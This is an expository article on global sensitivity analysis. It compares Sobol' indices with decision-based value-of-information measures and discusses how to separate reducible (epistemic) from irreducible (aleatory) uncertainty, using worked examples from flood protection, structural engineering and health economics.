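# Separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty in sensitivity analysis, and scaling the value of information by a perfect model

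## What sensitivity analysis asks, and the two kinds of uncertainty

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how uncertainty in the inputs of a mathematical model relates to uncertainty in its output. An input, which much of the literature calls a "factor", is any quantity that goes into the model whose exact value the analyst doesn't know, such as the crest height of a dike, the rate at which bedrock rises, or the chance that a patient survives an operation. The output is whatever the analyst wants to predict, such as flood damage over a century. Typically the analyst describes the inputs by probability distributions, runs the model for many combinations of input values to get a spread of outputs, and then works out which inputs produce that spread.

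In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) distinguish local methods, which examine the model around one chosen point, from global methods, which cover the whole range of possible inputs and generally need the inputs' probability distributions. A decision-maker who does not know where in that range the true values lie needs a global method. Analysts usually run one to decide which input to study further when research money is limited.

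### Effect on the output

The best-known answer is the Sobol' index, which takes its name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol' (1926–2025). In their tribute to him, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, put the question behind his work as how much of the output's uncertainty each uncertain input causes. For an output $Y$ and an input $X_i$, with all inputs independent, the index is

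$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The inner term $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average output when $X_i$ has some particular value and everything else remains uncertain. The numerator measures how far that average moves as $X_i$ ranges over its possible values, so $S_i$ is the share of the output's variance that one would expect to vanish on learning $X_i$. Francom and Nachtsheim computed the indices for a ten-input model of the stress in a material under strain. One input on its own accounted for about 70% of the variance, and the next most important for about 10%. (Inputs can also act jointly. The index above leaves such interactions out, and a separate "total" index includes them.)

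An input can have a large Sobol' index and still be irrelevant to the decision. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe a case from Switzerland, where the national radioactive waste cooperative, Nagra, had three candidate regions for a deep repository. One criterion was erosion, measured by the probability that the repository would be exposed within a million years. The average rate of rock uplift strongly affected that probability and had a large Sobol' index in all three regions. Yet one region, Nördlich Lägern, had the lowest probability of exposure whatever the uplift rate. Knowing the rate precisely would have greatly improved the forecast without changing the recommendation. The actual selection involved thirteen criteria and the example covers only one, but it shows the difference between sensitivity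 of the output and what decision analysts call decision sensitivity.

### Expected utility and the value of learning an input

Measuring decision sensitivity takes a description of the decision as well as a model of the world. Let $a$ stand for one of the available options. The utility $u(X, a)$ is a number for how good the result is, by the decision-maker's own lights, if the inputs have the values $X$ and the choice is $a$. In the simplest cases it is money, benefits minus costs. Since $X$ is uncertain, decision theory tells the decision-maker to average the utility over the distribution of $X$, which gives the expected utility of each option, and to take the option with the highest average:

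$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(X,a)].$$

This is the best decision now. Suppose instead that the decision-maker learns, before choosing, that the input $X_i$ has the value $x_i$. The other inputs remain uncertain, so there is still an average to take, this time with $X_i$ held at $x_i$:

$$a^*(x_i) = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(X,a) \mid X_i = x_i].$$

For some values of $x_i$ this will be the same option as before and for others it may not be. The *information value* of $X_i$ is the expected gain from choosing after learning it:

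$$V_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(X,a)\mid X_i]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(X,a)].$$

Much of the literature calls the same quantity the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. *Expected value of information*, in the documentation for the decision-modelling software Analytica, stresses the word "expected" to explain how this value can be calculated before anyone knows the input's true value. The calculation averages over what the decision-maker currently thinks the input might be.

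A small example makes the order of operations plain. A town can reinforce an old levee for €3 million, after which flood damage is negligible, or leave it alone. There is a 20% chance that the levee is weak, in which case leaving it alone leads to expected flood damage of €20 million. If it is strong there is no damage. In millions of euros:

- Deciding now: reinforcing gives −3 and leaving it gives 0.2 × (−20) = −4, so the town reinforces and expects −3.
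- Learning the strength first: the town reinforces a weak levee (−3) and leaves a strong one (0), and so expects 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6.

The information value of the levee's strength is the difference, €2.4 million. Suppose instead that even a strong levee led to expected damage of €3.5 million without reinforcement. In this simplified version of the Swiss case, reinforcing would be better whether the levee was strong or weak, so the information value would drop to zero, although the forecast damage without reinforcement would still vary between €3.5 million and €20 million depending on the strength.

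Information value is never negative for a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and can use the information freely. The original choice $a^*$ remains available whatever the value of $x_i$, so the best option given $x_i$ does at least as well as $a^*$ does given $x_i$. The gain is therefore zero or positive for every $x_i$, and so is its average. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, make the same argument for any data, including imperfect measurements. "Freely" means that the information costs nothing and causes no delay, that no rule dictates how the decision-maker responds to it, and that the options stay the same. A soil survey that takes two flood seasons does not meet these conditions, so the analyst has to account separately for the price of the survey and the effect of the delay.

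No real study reveals an input perfectly, so $V_i$ is an upper bound on the value of any research into that input. MUCM's *Sensitivity measures for decision uncertainty*, part of a toolkit for analysing complex simulators, makes this point about research planning. If utility is money and the decision-maker is risk-neutral, $V_i$ is also the most they should pay to observe the input before deciding. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) gives this definition and traces it to work by Howard and Raiffa in the 1960s.

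### From the economics of information to a sensitivity measure

Analysts thus began using information value to rank inputs only some thirty years after it was introduced. Pörn (1997), in *A Decision-Oriented Measure of Uncertainty Importance for Use in PSA*, proposed it for probabilistic safety assessment, the branch of engineering that estimates how often complex installations fail. Existing measures in that field identified the basic events that contributed most to the uncertainty about the failure rate. Pörn wanted to find the basic event that would be most valuable to learn more about when making a decision.

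Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, made the corresponding proposal in medicine. They objected that the measures then in use reflected only how likely the recommended treatment was to change, and not how much patients would gain from the change, which was often little. Information value reflects both, because it equals the probability that the decision changes multiplied by the average gain when it does. In the levee example, there is a 0.8 probability that the levee is strong, in which case the town changes its decision and saves €3 million, so the information value is again €2.4 million.

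*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) shows how much this can matter by reanalysing a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, offered 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had varied the inputs to see whether the recommendation changed, and judged it at least somewhat sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen put probability distributions on the inputs and found that learning any one of those five exactly was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks (about nine days at most). The input with the highest information value, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, was not among the five. Felli and Hazen had to reconstruct the distributions from the ranges that the original analysts thought plausible, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but the mismatch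 in the ranking of inputs is hard to explain by that alone.

The two ways of ranking coincide in one special case, where the decision is to name a number $a$ as close as possible to the output $Y$, with a penalty of $(Y-a)^2$. Before learning any input, the best guess is the mean of $Y$, and the expected penalty is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. After learning $X_i$, the best guess is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]$, and the expected penalty falls by $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i])$. Dividing this information value by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the gain from learning every input, gives the Sobol' index. Straub and colleagues conclude that the index suits decisions with a quadratic penalty and might not be a good measure for others.

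### Randomness and lack of knowledge

The formula for $V_i$ treats all inputs alike, but a decision-maker cannot learn all of them. For example, nobody can find out today how high the highest flood of the next century will be at a given levee. This uncertainty is *aleatory*, meaning that it comes from randomness no one can remove before the decision. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, such as uncertainty about the strength of the existing levee, is *epistemic*. Engineers can reduce it by taking soil samples or improving their model of how levees fail.

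The same phenomenon often involves both kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, and more records improve the estimate. Likewise, the height of the next great flood is aleatory, but the average height of such floods is an epistemic input that a longer record would make more accurate. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Concepts and Terms*, a chapter on flood planning by the US Army Corps of Engineers, explains why the difference matters in calculations. Random high and low stream flows tend to cancel out over the years, whereas an overestimate of the mean flow biases the calculation in the same direction every year.

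Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, use the usual practical criterion, by which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The classification therefore depends partly on the modeller. Li and colleagues find that many authors still mix the two kinds when they calculate a structure's reliability.

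### The go-or-no-go example

A deliberately bare decision shows what is at stake. Someone must choose between going ahead with a project and not going ahead. Not going ahead pays 0. Going ahead pays

$$\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two unknown parts of the project's average effect and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. All three are independent and normal. The sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ has mean 1, and its parts have variances 0.8 and 0.2. The noise has mean 0 and variance 9. Research can reveal $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which are epistemic, but not $\varepsilon$, which is aleatory. Utility equals the payoff. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke (2013), in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, use a choice of the same shape, between a normal payoff and zero, because it allows exact formulas.

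The best decision now is to go ahead, since the expected payoff is 1 and the alternative is 0. But the payoff has a variance of 10 and a 38% chance of being negative. Most of that risk is noise. There is a 16% chance that the average effect $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ is negative, which would make going ahead a mistake even on average.

Learning $\theta_1$ moves the expected payoff from 1 to some new value, and before the research that new value is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.8. The decision changes only if it is below zero. For a normal quantity with mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss avoided by stopping in those cases is

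$$V = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.8}$ this gives an information value of about 0.059 for $\theta_1$. The decision changes with probability 13%, and the average gain when it does is about 0.45. For $\theta_2$, with $\sigma = \sqrt{0.2}$, the information value is only about 0.002, because $\theta_2$ would have to fall more than two standard deviations below its mean to turn the project into a bad one. The Sobol' indices of the payoff are 8% for $\theta_1$ and 2% for $\theta_2$, a ratio of four to one. Their information values stand at about thirty to one.

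The noise has a Sobol' index of 90%, and the same formula with $\sigma = 3$ gives it an information value almost thirteen times that of $\theta_1$. This result is useless for guiding research, because no study can reveal $\varepsilon$. A benchmark that includes knowing the noise also can't show whether 0.059 is large, because it far exceeds anything a study could deliver. In July 2025 Straub and colleagues proposed a different benchmark, the expected value of a perfect model (EVPM), which is the gain from learning $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ together while $\varepsilon$ remains as random as before.

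## Deciding which inputs count as reducible

An analyst can't calculate the EVPM without first classifying each input as epistemic or aleatory. In the go-or-no-go example, the classification was given, but with real models the analyst has to make it. Straub and colleagues describe a flood-risk model of the Bavarian Danube in which someone had to classify 14 inputs as epistemic and hundreds as aleatory.

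### Questions to ask about each input

For Straub and colleagues, an uncertainty is epistemic if the quantity is not inherently random but the decision-maker does not know it when making the decision. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen look instead at whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. The two definitions agree about most inputs, and together they suggest three questions:

1. Does the quantity already have a fixed value?
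2. Could anyone learn that value, at least roughly, before the decision is due?
3. Would a study show the value itself, or only the distribution that the value will come from?

An input is epistemic if it has a fixed value that a study could narrow down in time. If a study would show only the distribution, the input is a random quantity with uncertain parameters. The analyst should then put the quantity on the aleatory list and its parameters on the epistemic list.

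| Input | Fixed already? | What a study could show in time | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest height of a standing dike | Yes | The height | Epistemic |
| Highest flood of the next century | No | Only the distribution of such floods | Aleatory |
| Average height of such floods | Yes, if the climate is stable | A better estimate, from a longer record | Epistemic |
| Strength of rock along a tunnel, bid due on Friday | Yes | Nothing | Aleatory for this bid |

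The two definitions disagree about the tunnel. The strength of the rock is already fixed, so Straub and colleagues' definition makes the uncertainty about it epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition makes it aleatory, because no drilling rig can get there by Friday. The second classification is more useful for deciding what to study before bidding, but it needs a note that a later deadline would make the uncertainty epistemic.

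The cost of measuring an input should not affect whether it counts as reducible. If the bid is due in a year and drilling takes a month but costs €2 million, the rock strength is epistemic, even if drilling turns out not to be worth the money. The analyst can judge that only after calculating the information value and comparing it with the price. Imperfect measurement does not make an input aleatory either, since the information value is only an upper limit on what a study is worth.

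### A random load and its parameters

In their earlier paper on structural reliability, Straub and colleagues analysed the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, a steel tube 6 metres across that extends 30 metres into stiff soil. The foundation fails if the stress in the steel exceeds a set limit, and the probability of failure is about 3.7 in 10,000. The decision is whether to accept the foundation as it is or repair it. Failure costs 100 million, and the analysis covers repair costs of 10,000 and 100,000.

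The sideways load, $H$, is uncertain and follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many values. The engineers are also unsure of that distribution's two parameters, $a_H$ and $b_H$. Straub and colleagues remark that they could estimate an information value for $H$, but that it would not be meaningful because, as with the noise in the go-or-no-go example, nobody can reduce the uncertainty about $H$ directly. A measuring campaign can only supply better estimates of $a_H$ and $b_H$. With the cheap repair, these two parameters account for 36% and 63% of the summed information values. With the expensive one, they account for 36% and 28%, and most of the rest comes from the rate at which the soil gets stronger with depth.

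The law of total variance shows what the split does to the load:

$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(H \mid a_H, b_H)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid a_H, b_H]\big).$$

The first term is the scatter that would remain if both parameters were known, and the second is the part that comes from not knowing them. In the foundation model, $a_H$ averages about 2,275 kilonewtons and $b_H$ about 225, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. If $a_H$ is the location of the Gumbel distribution, $b_H$ is its scale and the two are independent, the load has a standard deviation of about 540 kilonewtons. Learning both parameters would reduce that to about 290, so roughly 70% of the load's variance comes from not knowing them. Classifying the whole load as aleatory would ignore that 70%, while classifying it all as epistemic would wrongly imply that measurements could remove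 the other 30% too.

There is another reason to separate a random quantity from its parameters, unrelated to the value of research. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that analysts who misclassify the inputs may miss this. Suppose the yearly chance that a river overtops a levee is either 1% or 5%, and the engineers consider both equally likely. If they treat each year as an independent draw at the average of 3%, they get a 78% chance of at least one overtopping in 50 years. But the unknown rate is the same every year, so the chance over 50 years is about 39% if the rate is 1% and about 92% if it is 5%, which averages to 66%.

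The soil under the turbine could lead to the opposite mistake, treating something fixed but unknown as random. Straub and colleagues describe the soil's strength at ground level, and its increase with depth, as varying from site to site. A further 82 variables describe how the soil varies within a site. But this turbine stands on one site, where the soil's strength is already fixed at every depth. Boreholes could reveal much of it, so all the soil inputs are epistemic by the questions above. The paper gives information values for the two site-to-site inputs but not for the other 82 variables, because the method could not reliably estimate values for so many at once and earlier work had found their importance to be small.

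Another example in the same paper has no such split. Its four inputs are a component's resistance, its load and two model errors. When all four are independent, the load has the largest information value in every decision the paper considers, between 35% and 49% of the total. The component is abstract, so the load could be something an engineer can weigh, like installed machinery. If it is a future storm, the highest-ranked input is one whose value no study can reveal.

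### How the deadline moves an input

Whether an input counts as reducible can depend on when the decision is made. While an engineer is choosing the dimensions of a concrete column in an office block, the concrete doesn't exist yet. Its strength will depend on the batch, the weather on the day and how well the crew compacts it. The supplier's test records can improve the engineer's estimate of the mix's average strength, but nothing can show the strength of this column before it is cast. If the owner wants to add two floors ten years later, a technician can test the column's strength by drilling out a core and crushing it. The strength is therefore aleatory for the first decision and epistemic for the second, even though the engineer might use the same probability distribution for both.

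Floods can also move from irreducible to reducible, though usually only in part. For a town deciding whether to reinforce its levee, the highest flood of the next century is aleatory, so none of its variance counts as reducible. If the same town is deciding tonight whether to evacuate, the relevant quantity is tomorrow's peak, which a forecast can partly predict. The peak can be written as the forecast plus the forecast's error. If the decision can wait for the evening forecast, the forecast is learnable and the error is not. Suppose the peak has a standard deviation of 1 metre before the forecast, and the error is independent of the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Then 91% of the variance in the peak counts as reducible for the evacuation decision.

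The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of guidance on earthquake hazard, gives the simplest example, a coin flip. Before the flip, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatory. After the flip, while the coin is still covered, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic. A rational person would bet the same way in both cases, which the panel used to show that the label is irrelevant to the decision at hand. That is right for the bet, but the label matters to someone deciding whether to pay to see the coin, because before the flip there is no result to see.

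### Whether the sorting has a right answer

Li and colleagues give the most objective account of the distinction, in which aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the person studying it. On that view, every input has a correct label, and a wrong label is a factual mistake. But they list variation in material properties and dimensions among the sources of aleatory uncertainty, and an engineer can measure both in an existing building. Their labels are better suited to a design that many builders will use than to one particular building.

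The panel on earthquake hazard found a similar problem with models. An analyst can model earthquakes in the eastern United States as striking at random across a region at a constant average rate, or as coming from a number of faults whose positions, directions and states of stress are uncertain. Geologists know so little about these faults that both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty, but far more of that uncertainty is epistemic in the fault model. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately lack of knowledge.

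This matters for some decision rules and not for others. Seismologists often report a median hazard, taken across the epistemic uncertainty, and that median changes with the choice of model, although the mean hazard does not. A decision-maker who maximises expected utility works with means, so the best decision now is the same however the analyst sorts the inputs. The EVPM, like the median, depends on which inputs the analyst treats as epistemic.

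Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reach the same view by a different argument. They first note that nobody can say how a coin will land, but someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" can look it up. They then ask what "reducible" means if the analyst may change the problem. Their example is a program that sorts objects into two classes using one measured feature. The classes overlap over some range of that feature, and no amount of training data will let the program tell them apart there, so the uncertainty is aleatory. Adding a second feature separates the classes cleanly, so what looked like chance was due to a missing measurement. But a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatory uncertainty goes down.

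Hüllermeier and Waegeman support this by citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who consider the two terms unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Straub and colleagues' own work is an example. They describe a levee's capacity to withstand a given water level as epistemic uncertainty, yet in their Danube model they treat the performance of individual dike sections during a flood as aleatory. Both choices are defensible, because the soil inside a dike can be tested now, but whether a section gives way in a particular flood may also depend on what happens during the flood. An analyst could split each section's performance into its present strength, which is epistemic, and an aleatory remainder, but might reasonably choose not to in a model with hundreds of aleatory inputs.

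In each of these cases something else changed first: the model of the faults, the number of features, or the date of the decision. So none of them shows that the sorting is arbitrary once the model and the deadline are settled. That fits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's position better than Li and colleagues'. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also defend the sorting on practical grounds, since it identifies the uncertainties that the modeller has some prospect of reducing. Where two sortings seem equally reasonable, the analyst can try both. PNNL, a US national laboratory, did this for a nuclear safety study to see whether the findings would hold up if analysts labelled the uncertainties differently. It mentions a view sometimes heard in the field that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it affects nothing relevant to the decision.

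### Two critiques from machine learning

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would drop the two terms because machine-learning researchers use them for too many things. "Aleatoric" (the usual spelling in that field) can mean the scatter in a model's training data, the scatter in its test data, or the uncertainty that would remain in its predictions after unlimited training. These can differ, and they may not even concern the same quantity, as when someone uses the results of coin tosses to predict the coin's bias.

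Their replacement starts from a decision. Let $z$ be the unknown quantity, $a$ the action, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. The uncertainty in the current beliefs $p_n$, formed from $n$ observations, is the expected loss of the best action under those beliefs:

$$h[p_n] = \min_a \, \mathbb{E}_{p_n}[\ell(a,z)].$$

If the loss is the squared error of a guess, $h$ is the variance. If the decision-maker has to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, $h$ is the Shannon entropy. So two people with different decisions to make should measure uncertainty differently. Next, imagine collecting more and more data according to some definite plan, until the beliefs settle at $p_\infty$. The expected value of $h[p_\infty]$ is the irreducible part of the uncertainty, and the reducible part is what is left:

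$$\text{reducible part} = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big].$$

The loss, the method of learning from data and the plan for collecting data completely determine the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, so the analyst never has to decide whether anything is "really" random.

They test common estimates of the reducible part on a fair coin whose bias the model doesn't know, and find that the estimates can be far off after only a few tosses. A version with squared error can be worked out by hand. A statistician starts by regarding every bias as equally likely, then sees one toss land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is now 2/3, and the uncertainty about that toss, measured as variance, is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. Averaging over the possible biases, the statistician expects 0.167 of this to be irreducible and further tosses to remove the other 0.056. But the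 coin is fair, and a fair toss has a variance of 0.25, so unlimited tossing would *raise* the uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.25. The statistician correctly classed the bias as epistemic and the next toss as aleatory, but the estimate of the reducible part was wrong because it relied on beliefs formed from one toss. Estimates of the value of information also depend on current beliefs, so they can be wrong for the same reason.

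The proposal is closer to the EVPM than its title suggests. Its reducible part equals the EVPM if the loss is the negative of the utility, the data eventually determine every epistemic input, and the averages use the analyst's own probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues don't think this limit should get much attention in practice, since nobody has unlimited data. They would rather estimate the reduction expected from a limited amount of data, which is the expected value of sample information for someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Straub and colleagues also calculate this value, and in their example it rises towards the input's information value as the sample grows. A decision-maker considering a particular survey should probably ask for this figure as well.

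Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the usual definition and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The definition is the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove, and the measure is the amount of information that a hidden cause carries about the quantity of interest. In Young's counterexample, the hidden cause is a fair coin $J$, and the task is to predict an observation at place 1, which always equals $J$. All the data come from place 0, where every observation is a coin flip independent of $J$. By the measure, all the uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew $J$ would know the answer. Yet a million observations from place 0 leave the odds even, although one observation from place 1 would remove the uncertainty.

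An engineering equivalent is a levee that has held every year but has only ever faced 4 metres of water. Another twenty such years would reveal little about how it would perform at 6 metres, but testing the soil inside it might reveal a lot.

Young also considers a less reliable second source. If an observation at place 1 matches $J$ only 90% of the time, data from place 0 still remove none of the reducible uncertainty, while ten observations from place 1 remove more than 98% of it. If 1% of the data come from place 1 and the rest from place 0, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 78 observations. In a related construction, more data from the wrong source slightly increase the epistemic uncertainty.

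Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: the aleatoric part, a part that more of the same data would reduce, and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. Young considers the objection that most people call uncertainty "reducible" if *some* data would help, not only more of the same. Young replies that this definition makes reducibility depend on which data one allows, and that the systems people build use the narrow meaning anyway. Many of them respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source.

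The objection is stronger in sensitivity analysis than in machine learning. The value of information is calculated as if the decision-maker learns the input, by whatever means, so Young's example doesn't change the number, but it does matter for how the analyst reports it. From the label "epistemic" alone, the decision-maker can't tell whether to commission ten more years of gauge readings or one borehole, so the list should name, next to each epistemic input, the study that would reveal it. If nobody can name one, the input probably belongs on the aleatory list.

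Neither critique removes the need to separate reducible from irreducible inputs. Someone with a research budget has to know which inputs a study could provide information about, and both proposals divide the inputs for that purpose. The panel on earthquake hazard, though sceptical about labels, reached a similar conclusion. A project's owner may have to pay for a costly retrofit if a later estimate of the hazard goes up, and gains little if it goes down, so the owner should care how much the estimate might change over the project's lifetime. In the panel's view, that depends on how much of the total uncertainty future knowledge might explain, whatever the analyst calls that uncertainty today.

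### The terms in health economics

Health economists make much the same division but use four terms instead of two. Suppose a model compares a new drug with the existing one for preventing strokes.

*Stochastic uncertainty* is the chance variation between identical patients, as when two people each have a 10% risk of stroke and only one has a stroke. It is aleatory. *Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the 10% itself, and it is epistemic. If the figure comes from a trial in which 40 of 400 patients had a stroke, its standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and a larger trial would reduce the error. The two kinds of uncertainty are related in the same way as $H$ and its parameters.

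*Heterogeneity* is variation between patients that their characteristics explain. For example, the 10% might be an average over two equal groups, with a 16% risk for patients who carry a certain gene and a 4% risk for those who don't. Heterogeneity doesn't belong on either list. If doctors can test for the gene, it makes sense to decide separately for each group. If nobody has noticed the gene, the difference looks like chance, and discovering it has the same effect as the second feature in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example. For an engineer, the differences in soil between turbine sites are heterogeneity, and the soil under one chosen site is a parameter to estimate.

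*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about the form of the model, such as whether the drug keeps working after the trial ends. It is a lack of knowledge that a longer trial could reduce. But it usually has no input of its own, and the analyst can't calculate its information value without adding one, such as a switch between "the effect lasts" and "the effect fades" with a probability for each.

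The term EVPI can mislead readers moving between the fields. Health economists normally average over individual patients before calculating the value of research, because the decision is which drug to offer to everyone. Their EVPI is therefore usually the gain from learning all the parameters while chance differences between patients' outcomes remain unknown, which Straub and colleagues call the EVPM.

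## Averaging over the randomness before ranking the inputs

Health economists average over individual patients before they calculate the value of research, and Straub and colleagues take the same step for any model that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The analyst fixes the epistemic inputs at one set of possible values, averages the utility of each option over the aleatory inputs, and repeats this for other possible values. The result is a *reduced model*, in which the utility depends only on the epistemic inputs and the decision:

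$$\bar u(x_{\mathrm{ep}},a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(X_{\mathrm{al}},X_{\mathrm{ep}},a)\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}=x_{\mathrm{ep}}\big].$$

Here $X_{\mathrm{ep}}$ denotes all the epistemic inputs and $X_{\mathrm{al}}$ all the aleatory ones. The average must use the distribution of $X_{\mathrm{al}}$ given $X_{\mathrm{ep}}$. For example, if the average height of great floods is an epistemic input, each possible value of that average has its own distribution of floods. The levee example already used a reduced model, because the €20 million of damage behind a weak levee was an average over possible floods. In the go-or-no-go example the noise averages to zero, so going ahead has a reduced utility of $\theta_1+\theta_2$, and not going ahead still has a utility of 0.

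Averaging leaves the information value of every epistemic input as it was. That value depends on the utility only through its expectation given $X_i$, and by the law of total expectation

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X,a)\mid X_i]=\mathbb{E}[\bar u(X_{\mathrm{ep}},a)\mid X_i].$$

So $\theta_1$ is still worth 0.059 and $\theta_2$ about 0.002. Averaging first helps in practice because the reduced output scatters less, which makes the effect of each epistemic input easier to see and estimate, as long as the averaging takes little computation. Krzykacz-Hausmann (2006), in *An approximate sensitivity analysis of results from complex computer models*, considers a double loop with the epistemic inputs in the outer loop, which is the natural way to rank epistemic sources of uncertainty.

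### The Sobol' indices before and after averaging

Sobol' indices do change. The law of total variance, applied here to the whole output, shows why:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}})\big].$$

The first term is the variance of the reduced model's output. The second is the average variance that would remain if we knew every epistemic input. For the payoff of going ahead, the two terms are 1 and 9. An analyst who counts the noise as an input divides by their sum, while one who averages over the noise first divides by the first term alone.

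| Input | Sobol' index, noise counted as an input | Sobol' index after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 8% | 80% |
| $\theta_2$ | 2% | 20% |
| $\varepsilon$ | 90% | – |

Zhu and Sudret (2020) prove in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* that this holds generally. Averaging doesn't change the numerator of an input's index, which is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]$, so both versions of the index always rank the epistemic inputs in the same order. However, the 8% is a share of all the variance in the payoff, while the 80% is a share of the variance that research could remove. Averaging also doesn't make the Sobol' index a measure of decision sensitivity. The ratio between the indices of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is four to one in both columns, but the ratio between their information values is still about thirty to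 one.

*Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes both versions for computer codes that return different outputs from identical inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) uses the averaged version for simulations of fracture networks, where the noise comes from the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. Ranking the seed alongside the physical inputs would be of little use to an engineer, because nobody can study it and, as the paper points out, there is no meaningful distance between seeds.

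The ranking can look very different once only the epistemic inputs are left, as an example from structural engineering shows. In *Variance Decomposition in the Presence of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty*, McFarland and Riha consider a beam whose length, load, width and stiffness are all random, with each distribution estimated from a limited number of measurements. The output is the beam's reliability index, which rises as the probability of failure falls. That probability is an average over the randomness, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the parameters of the four distributions and the error of the beam model itself. They treat all the parameters of one distribution as a single factor, because measuring more beams, for example, would improve the estimates of both the mean length and its spread.

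| Factor | Measurements | Main effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 | 40% | 63% |
| Load | 25 | 18% | 40% |
| Width | 25 | 15% | 36% |
| Stiffness | 200 | 3% | 25% |
| Error of the beam model | – | 1% | 23% |

The main effect is the Sobol' index, and the total effect adds every interaction involving the factor. As McFarland and Riha note, stiffness strongly affects how a beam behaves, but 200 measurements have left little to learn about its distribution. Length ranks first largely because few beams have been measured.

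I would trust the main effects here more than the total effects. The main effects sum to 77%, leaving 23% for interactions, and each factor's total effect exceeds its main effect by 21 to 23 percentage points. Almost all the interaction would therefore have to involve all five factors at once, which seems unlikely for a beam. Random error left over in each calculated reliability index would produce the same pattern, because it adds the same amount to every total effect and nothing, on average, to the main effects. McFarland and Riha interpret the difference between total and main effects as interaction.

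### Averaging the output instead of the utility

Often the inputs affect the utility only through one output, such as the damage from a flood. It is then tempting to average the damage over the randomness first and apply the utility to the average. This gives the right expected utility if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u'(Y,a)\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}\big]=u'\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}],a\big),$$

where $u'(Y,a)$ is the utility as a function of the output and the decision. Straub and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that $u'$ is linear in the output. Benefits minus costs, in money, meet it. So does a fixed cost for a failure, which is why an analyst can multiply that cost by the probability of failure. The probability is itself an average, of an output that equals 1 if the structure fails and 0 if it doesn't.

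Suppose instead that a loss is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and that the disutility is the square of the loss, because the decision-maker minds large losses disproportionately. The average disutility is $(0+100)/2=50$, whereas squaring the average loss gives $5^2=25$. A repair that prevents the loss and has a disutility of 30 is therefore worthwhile under the first calculation but not under the second.

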